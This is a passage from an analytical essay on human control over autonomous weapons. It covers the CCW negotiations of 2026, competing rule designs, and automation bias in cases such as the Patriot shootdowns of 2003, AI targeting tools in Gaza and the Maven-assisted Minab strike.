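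A uniform rule can also be too permissive. Under the "wider loop" approach that the Dutch government once advocated, commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan the attack. The original release would probably satisfy this rule, since the commander planned it. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept the approach for attacks on known objectives, but find it largely unhelpful when a weapon searches for targets that nobody has located.

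### A high default with agreed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini start from what they think human control is for, and give people three roles:

- **Fail-safe.** People must be able to prevent a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians or causing excessive incidental harm.
- **Accountability.** Someone must have enough control for a court to hold them responsible if the weapon breaks the law. Criminal responsibility usually requires intent or knowledge, and a commander who could not foresee a bizarre recognition error may have had neither.
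- **Moral agency.** A person must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers.

They then propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, its location and how the weapon works. The "then" part sets one of the five levels of human control. Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states may use a level with less human control only under an exception they have agreed internationally.

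| If the weapon | Then people must have at least |
|---|---|
| attacks objectives that planners already know and have located | level 3, to confirm that nothing relevant has changed |
| attacks people or crewed objects where there are no civilians, as on the high seas | level 3, to check whether anyone is surrendering or wounded |
| has an exclusively defensive function | level 4 |
| loiters, learns or operates in a swarm | a higher level than it would otherwise need, usually 1 or 2 |
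| falls under no agreed exception | level 1 or 2 |

Level 5 is incompatible with meaningful control, but Amoroso and Tamburrini treat such an attack as level 1 if the limits on space and time are so tight that the commander in effect chooses the targets. Their example is a salvo of missiles fired at a specific line of tanks, in which the missiles only divide the tanks among themselves. They do not make this exception for a Brimstone missile that searches a "kill box", an area its operator has designated, because there the missile chooses the target.

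The release over 400 square kilometres clearly falls under the default, so an officer would have to choose each vehicle. The hilltop case is less clear because planners have located the vehicle, which points to level 3, but the munitions loiter, which points to level 1 or 2. If the attack were also short, the limits might be tight enough to count as the commander's own choice. The scheme has no rule for which consideration prevails, so negotiators would have to settle many such conflicts.

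The main objection to a graded rule is that it creates too many cases to negotiate. Even a simplified version involves seven yes-or-no questions: whether the mission is defensive, whether planners know the target, whether people are in it, whether civilians are nearby, and whether the weapon loiters, learns or swarms. Together they produce 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that negotiators needn't discuss all of them, because the default covers any combination they haven't reached. They also hope that exceptions for defensive systems would win over governments that fear losing those systems.

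The default solves the drafting problem better than the political one. Because it applies until states agree on an exception, it protects civilians when negotiations stall. But this also means that a government that already owns loitering munitions would be unwise to accept the default before securing an exception, since any rival could block one under the Convention's consensus practice.

### A duty to anticipate and limit effects

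A rule can avoid setting levels of control by regulating what the weapon does. The ICRC told the Group that existing law requires users to be able to "anticipate, direct and limit" their weapons' effects, according to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 1 September 2026. That morning, France had said that commanders decide the form of control case by case, based on the weapon, its mission and the area of use.

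The commander would have to estimate which objects the twelve munitions will strike and who will be nearby. With the earlier figures, about half of all matches are wrong when 600 other vehicles share the area, so the commander could not direct the effects at radar vehicles. The same munitions would be acceptable over the hilltop without a radio link, because there is nothing else there for them to hit. The commander could also meet the duty by closing roads, choosing a smaller warhead or approving each strike.

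This flexibility makes the duty hard to enforce, since the person who wants to use the weapon also makes the forecast. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning session, Russia objected to making anticipated consequences a mandatory element of control, and asked who would decide how correctly someone had forecast them. Ukraine's statement that afternoon contains an answer, which is to judge the forecast by what a reasonable military commander would have expected. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used that standard, and later practice has reaffirmed it. A commander's forecast can therefore turn out wrong and still meet the standard, if it was reasonable given the information available.

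But courts apply that standard after people have died, and most strikes never reach a court. To address this, the ICRC proposes prohibiting the weapons that are hardest to control and requiring certain minimum measures for the rest. Israel wanted the text to focus on the legal outcome rather than on how decisions are made. Both could support a duty concerning an attack's effects, but Israel's version would let each armed force decide how to meet it.

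### A single score

A score appears to offer more precision. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) propose one for software that states use to attack computer systems. They rate five components from 0 to 1 and multiply each by a weight:

- how well the state understands the system (0.25);
- how well it can predict the system's actions (0.25);
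- whether it can override them (0.30);
- how much time it has to intervene (0.10);
- whether it can audit them afterwards (0.10).

The total must reach a threshold of 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R), where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. Nayak and colleagues set R at 15 for illustration, though no court has adopted that figure. The second term is then 0.28, and the threshold is 0.875 if π is 85% and 0.98 if the targets are wholly civilian.

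The method is easy to adapt to munitions, though it was not designed for them. Suppose the engineers fully understand the twelve munitions (1). The commander knows the type of target but not the vehicles (0.5), recall depends on a radio link that may fail (0.5), nobody has time to react once a munition has visibly chosen its target (0), and the force keeps records that no outsider reviews (0.5). The weighted total is 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.15 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.575. If π is 51%, roughly the share of false matches over the large area, the threshold is about 0.64, so the release fails the test. If the munitions are released over the hilltop instead, the commander can predict the target, which raises the total to 0.70. If π there is 5%, the threshold falls to about 0.32, and the release passes.

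These results are sensible, but the same arithmetic can hide a complete lack of control over one component. In the next table, one component scores 0 and all the others score the maximum of 1.

| Component at zero | Total | Threshold 0.64 | Threshold 0.875 | Threshold 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.75 | passes | fails | fails |
| Predict | 0.75 | passes | fails | fails |
| Override | 0.70 | passes | fails | fails |
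| Time | 0.90 | passes | passes | fails |
| Audit | 0.90 | passes | passes | fails |

A munition that nobody can recall would pass at the threshold for the large area. At a threshold of 0.875, a munition with a perfect recall link would pass even if nobody had time to use the link, and it would still receive the full score for its override.

Nayak and colleagues note that a system scoring only 0.60 for override can still clear the total threshold of 0.875, so they require a separate check of each component. But any weapon that meets all the separate minimums also clears the total threshold, so the total no longer decides which weapons are acceptable. It may still help to compare systems. None of the eleven state-attributed cyber operations they scored comes near the threshold for civilian targets, and this holds even with large changes in the scores. The result for their hypothetical compliant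 system is much more sensitive to such changes. It scores 0.91, and would miss the 0.875 threshold if each component were 0.05 lower.

The threshold also fits awkwardly with IHL, under which an attacker may not strike a target that is 85% likely to be civilian, however well humans control the weapon. Nayak and colleagues say that a passing score does not certify compliance, but a government could easily present it as if it did.

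### How the Geneva draft combines the designs

The draft that the Group debated on 1 September has no levels and no score. It combines a duty on effects with a graded choice of measures, in four paragraphs:

- **Paragraph 35** says that autonomous weapons must only be used in accordance with applicable international law, in particular IHL.
- **Paragraph 36** says that "control and human judgment" are needed to uphold compliance. People exercise this control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects of the attack that the use will comply with IHL.
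- **Paragraph 37** lists factors that affect how they do so, including the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities.
- **Paragraph 38** lists measures: a responsible chain of command that assesses the legal obligations, limits on the weapon's effects, human authorisation of substantial changes to its parameters, and a way to deactivate or neutralise it.

Under this text, the commander could release the twelve munitions without supervising them, after determining that the expected effects would be lawful. The presence of civilians in the 400 square kilometres would be part of the operational context and might require a smaller area or a recall link. The text does not specify how much smaller the area should be or when a recall link becomes necessary.

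The phrase "control and human judgment" reversed the earlier "human judgment and control". According to the United Nations transcript, the chair made the change because several delegations found "human" directly before "control" ambiguous. Israel supported him because it thought the old phrase suggested continuous human control over the weapon's operation. Egypt objected that judgment should come first, because people decide what the law requires and then use control to carry out that decision. It feared that if control came first, a state might rely on technical mechanisms and treat judgment as an afterthought. Pakistan was concerned that "control" without "human" would let a reader suppose that a machine could control itself.

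The proviso in the second sentence probably matters more than the order of the words. Pakistan argued that "provided they determine" could let the determination substitute for control. A commander could satisfy the paragraph by concluding in good faith at noon that the release will be lawful, even if no one could then restrain the munitions. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. A careful commander with no recall link lacks that capacity. Norway wanted to extend Ireland's proposed safeguard to cases where changing circumstances require people to reassess their judgement.

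Other countries, including the United States, thought the proviso was too strict. Israel feared that readers would think it required a determination for each use, and Russia proposed deleting it.

Delegations also disagreed about whether users must take all the measures in paragraph 38. The chair had avoided "must" and "should", so the paragraph stated only that the measures "include" those listed. South Korea, Czechia and Canada read the list as examples. The ICRC said all of the measures were required, although their details would vary. Norway called the chair's wording "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Both groups could accept this wording, but a commander could not tell from it whether a recall link is compulsory.

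### Whether control is a legal standard

The United States objected to the wording and also told the Group that control and human judgement are components of complying with IHL but "should not be legal rules or standards". On this view, the law consists of distinction, proportionality and precautions, and control is a means of obeying them. Turkey added that a customary rule needs consistent state practice and a belief among states that the law requires it, and that human control over the use of force has not met that threshold.

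The United States accepted that the rules on attacks require people to make certain judgements in good faith, and that people need to put those judgements into effect through direct or indirect control. But it rejected a separate duty of control that a state could breach even when its attack complied with all the other rules.

The United Kingdom tried to connect control to existing law without making it a separate rule. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I already requires judgements about expected harm and military advantage, which armed forces carry out through what the British delegation called "measures of control". Some of these measures govern people and others govern machines, so the delegation did not think every mechanism of control had to be human, as long as people still make the judgements. This answers the American objection fairly well, but the amount of control then depends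 on what each government thinks the existing rules require.

Austria wanted the text to make clear that a person must exercise both judgement and control. It argued that someone has to judge a situation before deciding what control to exercise, and may have to do so repeatedly as the situation changes, so it asked for the text to refer explicitly to changing circumstances and reassessment. Austria did not ask for constant direct control, so its disagreement with the United Kingdom is mainly about whether the text should guarantee that people can revisit a judgement after launch.

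The dispute matters in practice. Suppose a commander releases the twelve munitions over the large area without thinking about civilians, and by luck they destroy twelve radar vehicles and harm nobody else. If control is a legal standard, the commander broke the law at the moment of release. If it is only a means, an investigator would have to show that the commander broke another rule, such as the duty to take precautions, which may well be possible but requires evidence of what was feasible at the time. A separate standard would make it easier to act before a weapon harms anyone.

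Stop Killer Robots welcomed the removal of the words "appropriate level" because, in its view, the level of judgement and control should always be the same, "which is to say sufficient", and only the measures should vary. Similarly, building codes require every bridge to be strong enough, although a motorway bridge needs more steel than a footbridge. Requiring the same level everywhere prevents a government from claiming that a difficult battlefield justifies less control. But the rule must also specify what the control should be sufficient for. If it means enough to comply with IHL, the requirement comes close to the duty on effects, and the United States might accept the idea while rejecting the label. If it means enough to respect human dignity as well, the earlier disagreement would arise again.

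The chair presented the adopted report to the Convention's members on 8 September and described a "requirement" of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, according to the United Nations transcript. The reference to armed conflict matches wording that the United States had proposed. Before the adoption, Turkey had stated that the text's references to control set no legal standard beyond existing IHL, according to the transcript of 4 September, so at least one government disputes the requirement's legal force. Turkey also cited the provision on mission parameters as paragraph 36(d), which suggests that the adopted report numbers these paragraphs differently from the draft.

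### The American directive

The United States regulates its own autonomous weapons through Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The 2012 version, which Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 revision kept that standard. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", which is consistent with the American view that no fixed level of human judgement suits every context.

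The 2023 version of the directive is a graded rule. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks, as long as they don't select people as targets. It also requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or get further instructions.

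The twelve munitions would need the senior review, because they search for targets and are not defensive. After approval, a commander could use them without choosing each vehicle. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default is the reverse, since a person would have to choose the target of every strike unless other states had agreed to an exception. The directive relies on officials within one government, who can also waive the review for urgent military need. The department can amend the directive without consulting anyone abroad, so it is easier to adapt than a treaty but less reassuring to an adversary.

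### What an inspector can see

Suppose an inspector examines two of the loitering munitions, only one of which needs an officer's approval before it dives. They have the same wings, camera and warhead, and differ only in a setting in the mission file. Even if the inspector could read that setting, a technician could change it minutes after the visit.

Existing weapons pose this problem. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot that can reportedly work in a fully autonomous mode, although the army apparently hadn't activated that mode. Someone looking at the robot could tell little about which mode it was in. A treaty that limits the number of missiles is much easier to verify, since inspectors can count them.

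Each design would require an inspector to find out different things. For a rule based on levels, the inspector needs evidence of who chose each target. Compliance with a duty on effects can be partly checked on the ground, because investigators can compare a strike with the area and time the user declared, but they cannot see what the commander anticipated. A score depends on nearly everything that armed forces keep secret. Nayak and colleagues worked from public reports and gave the lower mark where these lacked information, so a secretive state may score worse than its control deserves.

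Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that states declare which weapons they use under an exception, and on what grounds. They also take up a proposal by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann that states keep a record of each engagement. A treaty organisation could request the records if it had enough evidence to suspect illegal autonomous operation. The suspected state would hold the records and might alter them. It could reduce suspicion of tampering by immediately lodging a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if the file did. Inspectors could check a record against its fingerprint once they received it, and would not need to see the contents before then. This check would not detect an unrecorded strike or a record that was false from the start.

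Many governments would resist even this much access. Turkey said before the adoption that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data, and Russia wants each state to decide its own methods of control.

The lack of verification is a weaker argument against a duty of control than against a strict limit on capabilities. Targeting rules already depend on what commanders knew and intended, which no inspector can see in advance, and states accept those rules anyway. But a state that gives up a military advantage only on condition that its rivals do the same will want proof. A rule requiring human approval of every strike might delay that state's strikes by seconds that matter, and the state could never be sure that its rivals were accepting the same delay.

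### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Group recommended that the Convention's members endorse its elements at the Seventh Review Conference and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the outstanding issues, and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama together led the effort for a binding instrument at the conference.

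They did not get that mandate. According to Jurist, the conference approved a draft final document on 21 November, CCW/CONF.VII/CRP.1/Rev.1, that gives the Group 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing IHL already governs these weapons. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the absence of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. In *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International, a diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the result "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse.

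Most of the states that took a position wanted more. The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the number of supporters halfway through the conference. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The difference matters less than it would if the conference voted, because under the consensus rule far fewer states can prevent a treaty.

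The Group will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, but states have put off that choice until the drafting ends. Delegations will therefore have to argue over whether the control measures should be compulsory before they know whether the instrument itself will be binding.

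## Whether people control what they are assigned to control

A rule may require an officer to choose the target, but in practice the officer may only confirm what software proposes. One reason is automation bias, or over-trust in a machine's advice. This bias may lead an officer to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting a machine's advice when they should follow it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that result. The crew was in control, but the passengers would have been safer if the crew had deferred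 to the system.

### What a person needs in order to decide

To decide about a target, an officer needs time, information and a real option to refuse.

The officer needs enough time to form an opinion, which may take seconds for a missile over open sea and hours for a building in a town. The officer also needs information besides the machine's conclusion. An officer who sees only a photograph and the label "radar vehicle" can check whether the label looks plausible, but not whether the photograph is a year old.

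An officer's option to refuse an attack depends partly on what happens if the officer does nothing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of the Patriot, an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode it doesn't fire until an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An undecided operator therefore prevents the attack in semi-automatic mode but allows it in automatic mode. Superiors can also weaken the option to refuse without changing the software, for instance by asking officers to justify every rejection but no approvals.

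### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to tell whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some features were hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source was described as extensively tested.

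People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice.

These figures measure switching, which is sensible when the advice is right, so they aren't error rates. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so some of the switching may have been reasonable.

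Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
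| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, as an estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also switched their answers nearly twice as often when the advice came from a well-tested source as when it came from one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. But the cadets rejected correct advice about as often as everyone else. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some cadets may simply have trusted their first answer.

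The experiment doesn't prove that military training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the two surveys were three years apart. The cadets were also better at the task, although the difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

The experiment's design probably makes both groups look more independent than officers at an approval screen would be, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. An officer who receives a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first and may never form their own. Participants were also not in danger or many hours into a shift, as officers might be.

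### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March, and both of its crew died. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) gives an account of the British inquiry.

Commanders had decided why the battery could fire, which was to protect ground troops and itself from missiles. Its equipment largely determined how it attacked, and the aircraft's path determined where. The crew formally controlled what to strike and when, and had about one minute to decide. Their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's identification system, which should have answered automatically, and got no reply. They then fired, as their rules of engagement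 allowed.

The inquiry found that very little in that minute could have corrected the machine:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world rather than on the threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's identification system had a fault that its crew didn't know about.
- The battery hadn't loaded one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft used.
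- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- The army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Holding fire was therefore the most useful form of control, but the crew had learned the opposite in training.

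After this loss, commanders tried to give people more control over when the system fired. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, describes how they left it in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that somebody could check before it fired. On 2 April (the date in CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*), radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing its pilot.

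The officer had formal control over when the attack happened, and he did determine its timing, but without knowing it. According to Hawley, an army board recommended a reprimand because the officer hadn't stopped the engagement after launch. A military spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted, according to a December 2004 Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Hawley thought a reprimand would have been unfair because the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

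Both crews also used a system designed for a different kind of war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq there were only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. Hawley counts eleven engagements in total. Two were against friendly aircraft, which is one mistake per 20,500 coalition flights but 18% of engagements. That percentage is high because real targets were rare, as with the loitering munitions' false matches. A crew that had seen thousands of friendly aircraft pass without an alarm would have had little reason to doubt the system when it did raise one.

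### Target recommendations in Gaza

Human Rights Watch (2024) describes four of the digital tools Israel's military has used in its war in Gaza since October 2023. Each informs a different part of an attack.

| Tool | What it does, according to Human Rights Watch | Aspect it informs |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel | lists buildings and other structures to attack | what |
| Lavender | rates people by their suspected links to armed groups | who |
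| Where's Daddy? | purports to determine when a target is at a particular location | when and where |
| Evacuation monitor | tracks mobile phones to follow the evacuation of parts of northern Gaza | bystanders |

Formally, people controlled all five aspects. The Israeli military (IDF) says in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, last updated October 2026) that an analyst identifies each target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Its procedures also require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike.

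Unnamed Israeli intelligence sources gave the magazine +972 a very different account in 2024. Lavender reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 (Fortune, 2024). One source said he spent 20 seconds on each target and was merely a "rubber stamp" (The Conversation). Officers reportedly did not have to examine the basis for the machine's selection or the raw intelligence, and briefly checked that the target was male (Common Dreams). If so, they lacked information as well as time, because checking that a target is male doesn't establish that he is a fighter.

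The military says it is completely false that these systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them for strikes that violate international law. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that neither Lavender nor the Gospel may be the sole basis for identifying a target. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues say that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders accepted.

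The military mostly describes what its procedures require, whereas the sources describe what they say happened, and officers under pressure can neglect procedures. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, suggests that, if the reports are true, automation bias, demands for more targets and tiredness would explain the hurried reviews. Records of how long analysts spent on each suggestion, and how many they rejected, would help show how careful the reviews were, but the military's statement includes neither figure.

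If Kahn and colleagues are right, the people who set the acceptable level of confidence had the most control. A commander who lowers that level knowingly accepts more mistaken identifications. Accepting them would be a human policy rather than automation bias, and giving the analysts another minute per target would not change that policy.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The Maven Smart System, which runs on software from Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. American forces used it in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with its help, the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

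On the first day, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The sources agree on the main facts of the attack, but the software's role is much less certain.

The Minab strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

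Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. It also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Erfan (2026) relays these findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline overstates the findings, in which AI was only one of several causes.

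The Pentagon had not published its review by late November, so it is unclear who approved the target, how long they looked at it and what Maven showed them. David Petraeus, a retired American general, has said he believes a human made the final decision.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This is compatible with much of what Bloomberg reported. Software can work as intended and still recommend a school as a target if the data describe the building as something else.

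The weapons were reportedly two Tomahawk cruise missiles. If people approved the strike in the usual way for such missiles, they formally controlled every aspect of it except the exact harm to bystanders. But human control over the location does little to protect the people inside a building if those who chose the location have misidentified the building.

The war also raises the question of who controls the purpose of an attack. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that such systems mainly generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that they don't address whether more strikes lead to victory. An officer who approves a list of targets may know why each one is a military target but not what destroying them all is supposed to achieve.

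### How much time each target gets

If one person had reviewed 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break, they would have had an average of about 86 seconds for each. At the later pace of 13,000 targets in about 30 days, they would have had a little over three minutes for each.

More than one person reviewed the targets, so 86 seconds isn't an estimate of the actual time spent on each. That time depends on how many people worked in parallel. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, an American corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people, where the earlier cell had needed more than 2,000. The table applies those staffing numbers to 1,000 targets a day, assuming that everyone works around the clock and each target gets an equal share of their time.

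| Staff | Working time available per target |
|---|---|
| 1 person | 86 seconds |
| 20 people | 29 minutes |
| 2,000 people | 48 hours |

The number of people who worked on the Iranian targets isn't public, but the comparison shows that labour-saving software can also remove most of the human attention each target used to receive. An army could keep its staff and use the saved time for checking, but it could also cut staff or strike more targets.

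Preparation matters at least as much. Planners may have studied many of the first day's targets for months, in which case the final approval could reasonably take a minute. They also have more time before a war than during it, so the first day's targets may have been the best prepared. But facts established months earlier may no longer be true. If the reports about old satellite images are correct, an officer who studied the Minab file for an hour could have made the same mistake as one who studied it for 86 seconds, and a recent photograph would have helped more than the extra time.

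### Whether human approval is worth anything

Some critics conclude from such cases that human approval is worthless. Hawley comes close to this view, writing that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". In his experience, the American requirement of "positive human control" often meant little more than having somebody at the console.

The experimental results don't support such a general conclusion. Suppose the loitering munitions from the earlier example only proposed targets, and 12 of their proposals were wrong. An officer who approved everything would approve all 12. An officer who followed wrong advice at the public's estimated rate of 18.2% would approve about two, and one who followed it at the cadets' rate would approve about one. These rates come from a game with pictures of aircraft, so they only illustrate the scale. Even so, an imperfect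 reviewer can prevent most of a machine's errors if the errors are visible.

Adding reviewers may prevent few errors if they all rely on the same information. If two people each accept 18% of wrong proposals and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only about 3% of them. But if the second person sees the same picture along with the first person's approval, the figure could remain close to 18%. The several stages of review that the Israeli military describes are therefore a strong safeguard only if some reviewers have separate information.

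Training seems to help, but it can also do harm, since the Patriot crews had been trained to trust their system. The US Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught operators to question the system's classifications, but according to Hawley it didn't lengthen the training substantially. Interfaces also contribute to automation bias, even among highly trained users such as pilots, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Defense Science Board recommended changing the Patriot's software and displays as well as the training.

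The effect of tempo is harder to isolate. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the more difficult rounds combined less time with aircraft that were harder to see, so the additional switching can't be attributed to haste alone. Slowing down also has risks. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force withdrew the Patriot batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. The batteries shot down no more friendly aircraft. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, because permission would often have come too late to stop one.

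Weaker human review might matter less if recommendation software made strikes more accurate. Supporters of the software argue that it does, but the early record doesn't bear this out. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm rose after the AI was introduced. The rise alone doesn't show that the software increased harm, because the number of strikes or the rules for them may also have changed.

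Armed forces could measure the value of approval by inserting known errors, such as a school labelled as a barracks, into the proposals that officers review during exercises and counting how many the officers reject. They would need to include correct proposals too, since an officer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The officers should have no more time per target than they would in a war.
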